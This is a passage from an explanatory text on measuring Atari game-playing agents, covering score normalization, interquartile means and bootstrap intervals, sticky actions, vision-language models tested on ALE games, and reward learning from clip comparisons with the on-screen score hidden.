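$A$ is the trained agent's score minus the score of random play on the same version of the game. Subtracting the random score adjusts for modifications that make points easier or harder to get for everyone. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 on the original game and 400 on the modified one, while random play scores 100 on both. $A$ drops from 900 to 300, so the performance change is −600/900, or about −0.67.

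Agents performed worse on most combinations of game and modification. On several games, agents that learned from images failed after changes that made the game simpler or only replaced the pictures of the objects. This is fairly strong evidence that these agents had not learned the game as a person would understand it, since a new picture of a chicken does not change what the player should do.

The overall result is harder to interpret because some of the modifications change the reward. One version of Asteroids, for example, penalizes shooting, so an agent trained to shoot asteroids will lose points, as would a person who had not been told about the new rule. Delfosse and colleagues recommend that researchers report visual changes, rule changes and reward changes separately. They tested an ordinary algorithm with three runs per game, so the experiment does not show how Agent57 or other record-setting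 agents would perform.

Castro and Delfosse et al. mostly address different issues. Scores on the original games no longer separate the best agents very well, and they don't guarantee that an agent can handle a slightly different game. The second point matters for judging what an agent has learned to pursue. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but can also earn points by punching monkeys on the way. A good score doesn't show which of these an agent has learned to do, but testing it with the monkeys removed would help to find out.

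### Vision-language models at the joystick

The agents described so far train on each game separately. DQN used the same design for all its games, but a network trained on Pong could not play Breakout. A single vision-language model, which takes in images and text and responds in text, can be tested on many games without being trained specifically to play them. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 ALE games.

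The models respond far too slowly to play in real time, so the emulator pauses while they work. For each decision, a model receives instructions for the game, the current frame and up to six short records of earlier play, half recent and half from moments when it gained or lost points. It replies with a brief explanation and a list of one to ten actions. The emulator holds each action for three frames and then pauses again. The model also receives short messages when it has scored or lost a life.

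Each run lasts 30 seconds of game time, and the game restarts immediately if the player loses early. The length is fixed because scores under the usual rules depended partly on how long the player survived. In Demon Attack, fixing the length reduced the standard deviation between runs from 36 points to 14. The 30 seconds are counted at 30 frames per second, but the console draws 60, so a run seems to correspond to about 15 seconds at the original speed.

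Fu and colleagues chose the games by hand, whereas the 2013 selection was random. They wanted games that require perceiving motion and that a person could understand from a 30-second clip, which excluded board games and games with very rare rewards. Eleven of the 20 are shooters. The benchmark therefore tests quick reactions to moving objects better than it tests general competence.

They tested nine models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the makers of GLM, several at more than one level of reasoning effort, with ten runs per game. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and a program that acted at random consistently ranked near the bottom. The table gives average scores, with standard errors, for four of the models in four games.

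| Game | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Raid | 225.0 ± 23.9 | 300.0 ± 31.0 | 255.0 ± 45.3 | 217.5 ± 41.2 |
| Breakout | 4.5 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 3.9 ± 0.3 |
| Fishing Derby | −8.4 ± 1.8 | −7.2 ± 1.4 | −9.0 ± 1.3 | −8.0 ± 0.8 |
| Pac-Man | 31.6 ± 5.4 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 18.0 ± 3.6 | 13.9 ± 1.8 |

Every brick in Breakout is worth at least one point, so the best of these models broke at most four or five bricks per run. The negative scores in Fishing Derby mean that the computer-controlled opponent was ahead. With only ten short runs, many of the differences between models could be due to chance. The four models are practically indistinguishable in Fishing Derby, for instance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has a clear lead in Pac-Man.

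Conventional reinforcement learning agents did much better. The team found publicly available agents for 16 of the games, each trained on a single game, and they ranked first on 14. The comparison favors these agents because they had practiced the exact game in advance. But the vision-language models had written instructions for each game and as much time as they needed for every decision, so slow reactions don't explain their failures.

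To find the cause, Fu and colleagues showed models frames from ten of the games and asked multiple-choice questions about them. The models correctly answered between 61% and 100% of the questions about visible objects, but only 47% to 74% of those about motion. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort scored 100% on objects and 69% on motion. More reasoning did not reliably help. At high effort, Gemini's motion score fell to 60%, and GPT-5.4's overall accuracy fell from 86% to 82%. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, did better on motion than on objects and improved with more reasoning.

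The same weakness appeared during play. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examine 300 decisions by three of the players, and it identified failures in 106 of them. The largest group, 41 cases, were errors about how something was moving or where it would go. In a Breakout run, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and right when it was moving down and left, then moved the paddle right five times. Another 27 failures were errors in choosing or carrying out actions, and only one came from misunderstanding the rules.

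Some errors came from confusing the past with the present. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 placed a car to the right of the chicken when the car had already passed to the left, as if it were describing an earlier frame. The team took 28 cases in which a model had been wrong about where objects were and repeated each request with the full history and with only the current frame. The error persisted in 11 cases with the history and in three without it. This suggests that the history causes some of these errors, but removing it would create other problems because a single frame can't show motion.

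Longer histories could also make a model act less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to do nothing in 49% of its decisions during the second half of a Breakout run when it received the complete record of the run, compared with 0.7% when it received the short selection.

The weakness in perceiving motion may already be shrinking. To check how reliable GPT-5.6 Sol was as a judge, the researchers gave it the same multiple-choice questions. It answered 93% of the motion questions correctly, well above the best score among the models they had tested as players. They report no game scores for it, so it is unclear how much the improvement would help it play.

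## How game scores are measured, normalized and compared

An average of raw scores over dozens of games mostly reflects the few games that award the most points. In the AtariBench results, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 225 points in Air Raid and 4.5 in Breakout, for a mean of about 115. Doubling its Breakout score would have raised that mean by only 2%. Other pairs of games differ more. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while those in Chopper Command, a helicopter shooter, go up to 999,900, as Fan (2021) notes in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*.

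### Putting scores on a human scale

Researchers usually rescale each game's score before they combine games:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Here "random" is the average score of random play and "human" is that of a reference player, usually the professional games tester from the 2015 DQN study. This human-normalized score is 0 for an agent that matches random play and 1, or 100%, for one that matches the human. An experimenter who hides the score could replace the human reference with an agent trained on the true reward. A score of 1 would then mean that the agent trained on the learned reward did as well as the one trained on the true reward.

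In 2013, Bellemare and colleagues tried dividing each learner's score by the absolute value of the random agent's score. This gave values in the thousands for Freeway, where random play scores almost nothing, although the learners scored only 10 to 20 points. In Asteroids no learner reached 1, because random play beat them all. The researchers also had doubts about using human scores as a reference, since people often play without trying to maximize the score and bring knowledge that a general agent lacks. But they published five-game averages for a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600, which are enough to work through the formula.

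The table shows it applied to two of the 2013 learners. BASS represented the screen by recording which colors appeared where, singly and in pairs. LSH compressed whole screens so that similar screens shared features.

| Game | Random | Beginner | BASS | LSH | BASS, normalized | LSH, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 6,087 | 6,459 | 3,836 | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| Asterix | 288 | 620 | 860 | 987 | 1.72 | 2.11 |
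| Zaxxon | 0 | 820 | 2,069 | 3,365 | 2.52 | 4.10 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 156 | 665 | 509 | 11.60 | 8.35 |
| Boxing | −1 | −2 | 16 | 10 | −17 | −11 |

In H.E.R.O., BASS scored 5,747 points more than random play and the beginner scored 5,375 more, which gives a normalized score of 1.07. This sensibly describes an agent slightly better than a beginner. In Seaquest, the same calculation gives 557/48, or 11.6. That score is high because the beginner had barely improved on random play, not because BASS had mastered the game. Every additional 48 points added 1 to the normalized score in Seaquest, compared with every 5,375 points in H.E.R.O.

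The formula fails for Boxing because the beginner did worse than random play, which makes the denominator −1. BASS therefore gets −17, even though it had the best score in that row, and a higher raw score would produce an even lower normalized score. The result also depends on rounding. The detailed results give 15.5 for BASS and −1.5 for random play, and if the beginner's −2 is exact, the normalized score becomes −34.

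### What the mean and the median conceal

BASS outscored the beginner in all five games, but the mean of its normalized scores is −0.02, about the same as for random play. Its median is 1.72. LSH has a much higher mean, 0.83, but only because of Boxing, a game that BASS played better than LSH. Without Boxing, the mean is 4.23 for BASS and 3.79 for LSH.

Something similar happened in the full results of Bellemare and colleagues, who normalized scores against 37 very simple policies instead of a human. The best of these policies scored 2 points in Zaxxon, so LSH's 3,365 points became a normalized score of nearly 1,700. That one result adds about 31 to LSH's average over 55 games, which made LSH look far better than the other four learners.

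"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" also compares the learners in pairs, using a statistical test on the raw scores for each game. BASS did significantly better than LSH in 36 games and significantly worse in 17. This method avoids normalization, but it counts a small, consistent advantage the same as a large one.

With 57 games, the median is the 29th-highest score, so outliers such as Zaxxon have little effect on it. But an agent could also fall to the level of random play in the 28 lower-scoring games without changing its median. Fan adds that researchers can raise the median by tuning an algorithm for the games near the middle. To show how the mean can mislead, he cites Go-Explore, a method designed for games with rare rewards. Its mean score was higher than Agent57's, but it did badly in several ordinary games, including Breakout and Boxing.

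Agent57's developers preferred to cap each normalized score at 1 before averaging, so that a very high score in one game could not compensate for a failure in another. Agent57 came first on that measure, but MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model of the game, beat it on the uncapped mean and median. The cap is useful for measuring generality because the average rises only when an agent improves in games it still plays below the reference level. However, the capped score can't distinguish between two agents that are both above that level. Fan recommends reporting both the mean and the median.

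### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

The same algorithm can also get different scores each time researchers train it, because the network's initial weights and the agent's exploration are partly random. Repeating the training would show how much the scores vary, but it is expensive. In 2019, training one agent on one game took almost a week on a single GPU, so a single run on each of 61 games took about a year of GPU time. That estimate comes from Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*

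Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed ways to get more reliable comparisons from a few runs. One of them is the interquartile mean, which takes the middle 50% of runs across all games and averages them, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes. Suppose that eight runs have these normalized scores:

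0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1.1, 1.7, 3, 40

The ordinary mean is 5.84, almost entirely because of the 40. The median is 0.8, halfway between 0.5 and 1.1. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and the two highest scores and averages the other four, which gives 0.9. If the 40 became 400, the interquartile mean would stay the same. If the 1.7 became 2.1, it would rise to 1.0, while the median would not change. The interquartile mean uses more of the data than the median, so it needs fewer runs to give a precise estimate, as Agarwal and colleagues found.

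The interquartile mean discards half the scores. If an agent fails completely in a few games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, those failures will fall in the discarded bottom quarter. Researchers therefore sometimes also report the optimality gap, which counts only how far scores fall below a chosen threshold.

A summary score also needs a margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues recommend estimating it from existing runs with stratified bootstrap intervals. Suppose an experiment has five runs on each of ten games. A program picks five runs at random from the first game's five, with repeats allowed, so it might pick run 2 twice and leave out run 4. It does the same for every other game and calculates the interquartile mean of the 50 selected scores. After repeating this thousands of times, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. "Stratified" means that the program resamples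 each game separately, so every game always contributes five scores.

Bootstrapping works only if the existing runs are reasonably typical of what further training would produce. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs per game. With one run the method fails, because every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. Christiano and colleagues did a single run per game in their Atari experiments with human feedback, so bootstrapping cannot estimate how much their results would vary with new annotators or a new random start.

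Researchers can also plot the whole distribution of scores as a performance profile, which shows the fraction of runs that exceeded each normalized score. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the median is the score at which the curve crosses 0.5, and the mean is the area under the curve. The area equals the mean only when no score is negative. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, that algorithm has both the higher mean and the higher median.

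### World records as the reference

A normalized score of 100% means that an agent matched one professional tester, but other people have played much better. Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 games from the website Twin Galaxies and normalized them with the usual formula. The median record was about 4,400% of the human baseline, and the mean was 99,300%. The Rainbow agent had a median of about 200% and a mean of 800%. Rainbow had therefore beaten the tester in a typical game, but its scores did not show that it played better than the best people.

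Scores can also be normalized against the human record, so that random play is 0% and the record is 100%. On this scale, Rainbow's published results had a median of 4.2% across games and beat the record in only two.

Rainbow's median dropped to 2.6% when it was retrained under stricter settings, with sticky actions, all 18 actions available, and training episodes that ended only when the game was over. This drop of about 1.6 percentage points was nearly as large as the gain from Rainbow's six improvements to DQN, which was 1.8 points when both algorithms used the same procedure.

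Time limits also make scores harder to compare. Most studies stop an episode after 30 minutes and some after five, while people set many records over several hours. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its 30-minute score is roughly six times its 5-minute score. Strong agents all reach the limit with nearly the same score, and the remaining differences mean very little.

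Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the limit and ending an episode only after five minutes without reward. They need the five-minute rule because the emulator can get stuck. In Battle Zone, 20 hours of random actions sometimes neither earned a point nor ended the game. Fan prefers to keep the 30-minute limit, partly because an agent going around in circles in Kangaroo might never finish. The time limit explains little of the gap. Without it, Rainbow's median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%, although Rainbow beat three records instead of one.

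Long episodes also revealed errors in the reward. When the score in Asterix reaches one million, the counter resets to zero and the emulator reports a reward of minus one million. An agent playing almost perfectly could therefore finish with any score between zero and a million, and a weaker agent might appear to beat it. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. The fault would also corrupt simulated feedback, because a program that labels clips by their points would rank the moment of reaching a million as the worst in the game.

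They suggest several reasons why agents fall so far short of the records. One is reward clipping, which taught the agent in Bowling to avoid strikes and knock down the pins a few at a time. Another is that people understand what the pictures represent. In River Raid, a player can shoot a fuel container for immediate points or collect it and keep flying. People recognize that fuel is useful, but the agents did not and so died early.

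Later agents did much better. The table gives results from *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, in which Fan and Xiao (2022) compared their own agent, GDI-H³, with earlier ones on 57 games. R2D2 and Muesli are DeepMind agents.

| Agent | Training frames | Median, tester = 100% | Median, record = 100% | Records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231% | 4.9% | 4 |
| Muesli | 200 million | 1,077% | 24.9% | 5 |
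| R2D2 | 10 billion | 1,342% | 33.6% | 15 |
| Agent57 | 100 billion | 1,933% | 43.6% | 18 |
| GDI-H³ | 200 million | 1,146% | 50.6% | 22 |

Agent57 clearly leads GDI-H³ when scores are normalized against the tester's, but GDI-H³ leads when they are normalized against the record. Both rankings are valid, but they weight the games differently because the gap between the tester's score and the record varies from game to game.

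Even the leading agent in this table did not beat 35 of the 57 world records, which supports the complaint about "superhuman" claims. But the comparison is rather harsh on the agents, because a world record is the best single game anyone has registered, while an agent's score is normally an average over many games. The table is also not a neutral comparison of the agents, since Fan and Xiao were reporting on their own method and the other agents' scores came from studies with different settings.

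### Memorized button presses and sticky actions

The games in the original ALE had no randomness, so a program could score well by repeating one good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. A high score was therefore weaker evidence than usual that an agent responded well to what was on the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which stores the action sequences it has tried and the rewards they earned. Each time it plays a game, it follows the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action to see if that earns more. Because the same actions always produce the same result, one attempt is enough to learn exactly how many points a sequence earns. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, nearly twice DQN's score, and 1,432 in Space Invaders, more than twice DQN's. In an earlier study that used a different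 evaluation procedure, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. If the agent chooses action $a$ at step $t$, the emulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed at the previous step. The recommended stickiness $\varsigma$ is 0.25. The emulator applies the rule on every frame, including those the agent skips, until the new action takes effect. A new action therefore starts immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. In general, the probability of a delay of $k$ frames is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (The paper prints this formula with the two probabilities swapped.)

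The average delay is a third of a frame, too short to bother a player who is watching the screen. But the delays accumulate over a memorized sequence. Once a jump comes a frame late and misses its platform, the remaining button presses no longer match what is happening in the game.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, DQN and an improved version of the 2013 learners, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, with and without sticky actions.

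| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), normal | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

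With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell to about the level of random play. In the 2013 study, the random agent scored 288 in Asterix, 435 in Beam Rider, 0 in Freeway, 108 in Seaquest and 156 in Space Invaders. DQN's scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that it had been responding to the screen and not repeating a fixed sequence of actions. Sarsa(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders, so sticky actions may make some games a little harder even for an agent that responds to the screen.

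Other ways of adding randomness are less effective or more disruptive than sticky actions. Random idle steps at the start of a game change only the starting position, and programs like the Brute still do well. In Freeway they have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones stops memorization, but it can ruin good play in Q\*bert, where one wrong hop sends the character off a pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent approaching the edge can release the joystick early and will probably stop in time.

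Researchers still disagree about whether agents should be allowed to train with the games' randomness turned off. Go-Explore was trained this way to get its record results on Montezuma's Revenge, and its developers argued for having some benchmarks that allow this and others that don't. Toromanoff and colleagues keep the randomness on throughout because real tasks rarely repeat exactly.

Predictability could also make a learned reward look better than it is. An agent that always follows the same route visits few situations, so the reward model has to be accurate only in those. With sticky actions, the agent reaches many slightly different positions, so errors in the learned reward have more chances to affect its play.

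### Tuning on some games and testing on others

Researchers risk method overfitting when they tune an algorithm's settings on the same games they use to report results. In the 2013 study, researchers guarded against this by tuning on five games and testing on 50 others. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers had followed this practice inconsistently. Some tuned their settings on the full set of games, and some used different settings for each game. Castro reported in 2025 that separate tuning and test games had become less common and that researchers often used a single set for both.

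Toromanoff and colleagues partly addressed the problem. Their agent, Rainbow-IQN, became unstable with one of Rainbow's original settings, so they tried four other values on five games and kept the best. They included those five games in the overall results but excluded them from a second test, which used five runs on each of 14 games. The second test is more convincing, although they chose its games partly because the two agents' scores had differed most on them in the first run.

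Researchers also use fewer games because of cost, and their conclusions can then depend on which games they choose. In the 2013 results, a researcher who tested only H.E.R.O. and Seaquest would conclude that BASS was better than LSH, and one who tested only Asterix and Zaxxon would conclude the opposite. Castro found that the ranking of two modern agents, DQN and Rainbow, could also change dramatically with the choice of games, even with good statistics. He used interquartile means with bootstrap intervals, but those intervals estimate only how the result might change if he repeated the training on the same games, not if he had chosen different ones.

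In 2023 Aitchison and colleagues published Atari-5 and Atari-10, sets of five and ten games, to make the choice of games less arbitrary. They used a statistical method to select the games so that an algorithm's results on them predict its results on the full set and preserve the ranking of algorithms. Castro used Atari-5 for his experiments with frame skipping. The small sets help researchers who lack the resources to run the full benchmark, and a shared subset at least prevents them from picking the games on which their own method does best. But Castro points out that the selection still aims to reproduce a single overall score. A set that ranks conventional agents correctly may not correctly rank methods of learning rewards, which can fail for different reasons.

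Castro prefers to rely less on overall scores and to examine each game, asking where a method helps and whether those games have something in common. This is easier in tests of learned objectives, which tend to involve few games. Ibarz and colleagues used nine, so a reader can look at each result separately. An average over nine games would also be weak evidence for claims about Atari in general.

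### Training budgets and when to take the score

Comparisons also depend on how long each agent has trained. Early studies measured training in episodes, which favors better players because in many games they survive longer and so get more experience per episode. Machado and colleagues recommend counting frames instead. Papers also count agent steps, usually one for every four frames, so confusing the two typically causes a fourfold error. The table converts some common training lengths.

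| Budget | Frames | Agent steps | Continuous play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100k benchmark | 400,000 | 100,000 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| First checkpoint in Machado and colleagues | 10 million | 2.5 million | 46 hours |
| Standard run since DQN | 200 million | 50 million | 38.6 days |
| R2D2 | 10 billion | 2.5 billion | 5.3 years |
| Agent57 | 100 billion | 25 billion | 52.8 years |

Fan calculates that Agent57 played for 52.7 years, longer than the games had existed, so no human could have set a record with that much practice. He argues that an agent should count as superhuman only if it also learns as efficiently as a person, and he proposes dividing the normalized score by the number of training frames. That measure favors short runs, though, because scores usually rise quickly at first and more slowly later. Reporting scores at several fixed points is fairer, and Machado and colleagues do so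 at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. This matters because, as Castro notes, the ranking of algorithms can depend heavily on how long the experiment runs.

Researchers must also decide which version of the agent to evaluate. The 2015 DQN study tested the agent regularly during training and reported the best version, which hides any later decline. In Centipede, Sarsa(λ) reached a high score early in training and then lost most of its skill, while DQN peaked much lower but was more stable. The best score is also partly luck, because an agent tested fifty times will do unusually well on some of the tests. A researcher who wants to report the best version should test it again and use the second result.

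Machado and colleagues propose averaging the scores from the last 100 training episodes before each checkpoint, with no separate test. An agent whose performance has collapsed by then gets a low score, however well it played earlier. Because agents are scored while they are still exploring, this measure disadvantages methods that explore first and perform later.

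## Training an agent on a learned reward with the game score withheld

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games for 50 million steps per run without giving them the game score. The agents learned what to aim for from comparisons between short clips of their own play. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats this work as the primary reference. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the same procedure as three repeated steps: collect comparisons of the agent's recent behavior, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy on the learned reward.

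### One round of the procedure

The agent's network starts with random weights, so it plays its first games badly. An annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from this early play, and the reward model trains on those labels for 200 passes before the agent begins training. Without this pretraining, the agent would begin by maximizing the output of an untrained reward model, and it might learn a bad policy that it could never unlearn.

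Three processes then run at the same time. In the first, the agent plays, and at each step the reward model takes the last four processed screens and outputs a number that replaces the game's reward. A standard algorithm called A2C adjusts the policy to collect more of this predicted reward. In the second, a program picks clips of 25 agent steps, or 1.7 seconds, and sends them to the annotator in pairs. The third keeps refitting the reward model to the most recent labels, up to 3,000, so that new labels have enough influence when the agent starts doing something new.

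The reward model keeps changing during training, so the same screen can earn a different reward later. Christiano and colleagues chose A2C partly because algorithms of its type cope well with a changing reward. Ibarz and colleagues used a version of DQN, which trains on stored experience. Stored rewards would soon be out of date, so the team stored none and used the current reward model to calculate them each time the agent drew a batch of past experience.

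The annotator works hardest early on. If $T$ is the number of steps so far, the labeling rate is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\,000\,000}{T + 5\,000\,000},$$

so it falls to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. The reward model needs to be reasonably good from the beginning, but it also needs some late labels because a better agent reaches parts of the game that no earlier clip showed.

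Before labeling clips, the contractors played the game for five minutes. They then chose the clip in which "better things happen", using a short guide to good and bad events. In Pong, for example, getting the ball past the opponent was good and letting it past one's own paddle was bad. They could also mark a tie. If they answered "can't tell", the program discarded the pair. Because the guide comes fairly close to the games' scoring rules, the experiment tests whether comparisons can convey a known objective to an agent. It does not show how well they would work for an annotator who is still unsure what to want.

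Longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. As a compromise, Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which the time spent on a comparison grew in proportion to the clip's length.

### From a comparison to a reward

The annotator supplies a choice between two clips, while the agent needs a number at every step. To connect them, the reward model adds up its predictions over each clip and converts the two sums into a probability that the annotator prefers clip 1:

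$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". In the Atari experiments, $\hat r$ depends only on the screens, not the action. This formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

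Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 for the first clip and 0.2 for the second. Then

$$\hat P = \frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2} + e^{0.2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73.$$

Only the difference of 1.0 matters, so sums of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same answer. If the difference were 10, the model would predict the annotator's choice with 99.995% confidence, which is unrealistic because people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the choice is. Both teams therefore assume that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, and half of those random answers favor each clip:

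$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

In the example this lowers 0.73 to 0.71. The prediction can never go above 0.95 or below 0.05.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labels it received more probable, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \Big( y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \Big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the corrected probability $\hat P_e$ for the $i$-th labeled pair, and $y_i$ is its label: 1 if the annotator preferred clip 1, 0 for clip 2 and 0.5 for a tie. With a prediction of 0.71, the loss is 0.35 if the annotator chose the first clip and 1.23 if they chose the second, so a surprising label changes the network more. A tie gives a loss of 0.79, and training on it moves the two sums closer together. The correction also reduces the effect of a mistaken label. When the clips' sums differ by 10, a mistaken label gives a loss of about 10 without the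 correction and 3 with it.

A label applies to a whole clip and does not indicate which of the 25 steps made it better. The reward model can learn this only from many pairs. If the preferred clips in Pong show the ball passing the opponent and the rejected clips do not, assigning reward to that moment reduces the training loss. Giving some reward to whatever usually happens shortly before can also reduce the loss. Christiano and colleagues suggest that such early rewards explain why, in their robotics experiments, agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

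The labels barely constrain the scale of the reward. A simulated annotator always picks the higher-scoring clip, whether the margin is one point or a thousand, so its labels don't indicate which scale is right. The scale still affects the predicted probability, since doubling every predicted reward in the example would raise it from 0.73 to 0.88. Both teams rescale the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 before the agent trains on them. Ibarz and colleagues found that value by experiment and describe it as important for stable training.

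A few thousand pairs of clips are very little data for a network that must learn to interpret images. To limit overfitting, the teams held out about 37% of the labels and increased the penalty on large network weights whenever the loss on those labels rose too far above the training loss. Christiano and colleagues also trained three reward models on different random resamples of the labels and averaged their outputs.

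"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested a version in which the reward model learned to predict each clip's actual total reward instead of learning from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks. On Atari, the two versions performed very differently, but neither was consistently better across games. The paper notes that the Atari rewards were clipped, so the model had to predict little more than whether a clip's reward was positive or negative.

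### Keeping the score away from the agent

Most Atari games display the score on the screen, so withholding the reward signal is not enough. A reward model could learn to read the digits, and a good result would then show only that a neural network can recognize numbers. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven of their games, and also hid the count of remaining enemies in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues covered the score in their games the same way.

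Ibarz and colleagues also trained their agents on recordings of human play. At one point, the black rectangle hiding the score was in a slightly different position in the recordings than in the agent's own games. This difference reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on the recordings.

The end of an episode is a less obvious leak of information about performance, since most games end when the player does badly. Its effect also depends on an arbitrary constant in the learned reward. Adding the same constant at every step doesn't affect comparisons, so the labels don't determine whether an ordinary step is worth slightly more or slightly less than zero. An agent whose episodes can end has a reason to stay alive if that value is positive and to die quickly if it is negative.

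Both teams removed the signals for a lost life and a finished game. The game still restarts after it ends, but the agent treats everything as one endless episode. To make up for this, the simulated annotator applies a penalty to any clip in which the game ends. The agent never receives the penalty directly, and the reward model has to learn from the labels that such clips tend to lose their comparisons. Pong has no penalty, presumably because losing there already lowers the score.

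Because of the penalty, the simulated labels in the other games do not follow the game score exactly, although the researchers evaluated the agents on the score alone. The paper by Christiano and colleagues is also unclear about whether episodes ended when an agent lost a life. Its appendix lists this among the standard Atari settings but also states that the agent receives no such signal. If the setting applied only to the agents trained on the true reward, they had extra information about dying, which put the learned reward at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

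### Seven games without the score

Christiano and colleagues ran each game with 3,300 and with 5,500 simulated labels, and once with 5,500 labels from people. (One sentence in the paper gives the simulated counts as 350, 700 and 1,400, but those are the counts for the robotics experiments.) Each label covers two 25-step clips, so 5,500 labels cover 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of a 50-million-step run.

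The paper presents the results as graphs. Ibarz and colleagues later published rounded scores for six of the games, alongside scores for their own DQN agent trained only from simulated comparisons. The last column of the table gives the original paper's description of how A2C trained on the learned reward compared with A2C trained on the true reward.

| Game | A2C, 3,300 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | A2C compared with the true reward |
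|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 1,000 | close in the end, but slower |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 5,800 | close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 100 | never caught up |
| Space Invaders | – | – | – | never caught up |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | both struggled |

Pong is the clearest success. The agent scored 20, one point short of a perfect game, after a program had evaluated less than 1% of its play. In Space Invaders, the agent often got past the first level but never matched the agent trained on the true reward. The original paper reports a Breakout score of 50 "with enough labels", which is somewhat better than the result in the table.

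The zeros in Enduro are almost no evidence about how well reward learning works. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so A2C made little progress even with the real reward, and a reward model can learn only from clips that the agent produces. The DQN agent scored 1,600 from the same type of labels, and contractors' labels helped the A2C agent make progress too. In Q\*bert, however, the agent with human labels never got past the first level.

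The two algorithms reached very different scores from similar feedback. DQN scored five times as high as A2C in Breakout, while A2C scored more than three times as high as DQN in Beam Rider. The teams also differed in how they chose clips and in other details, so the learning algorithm may not explain all of the difference in scores. Still, a game score depends on both the reward model and the agent, so researchers comparing two methods of learning rewards should train the same kind of agent on both.

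By 2017 the feedback was already cheap. A run took about a day and cost around $25 in computing, while 5,000 human labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Their conclusion applies to labels a contractor can produce in a few seconds, since labels that need an expert would cost more.

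### Adding an expert's recordings

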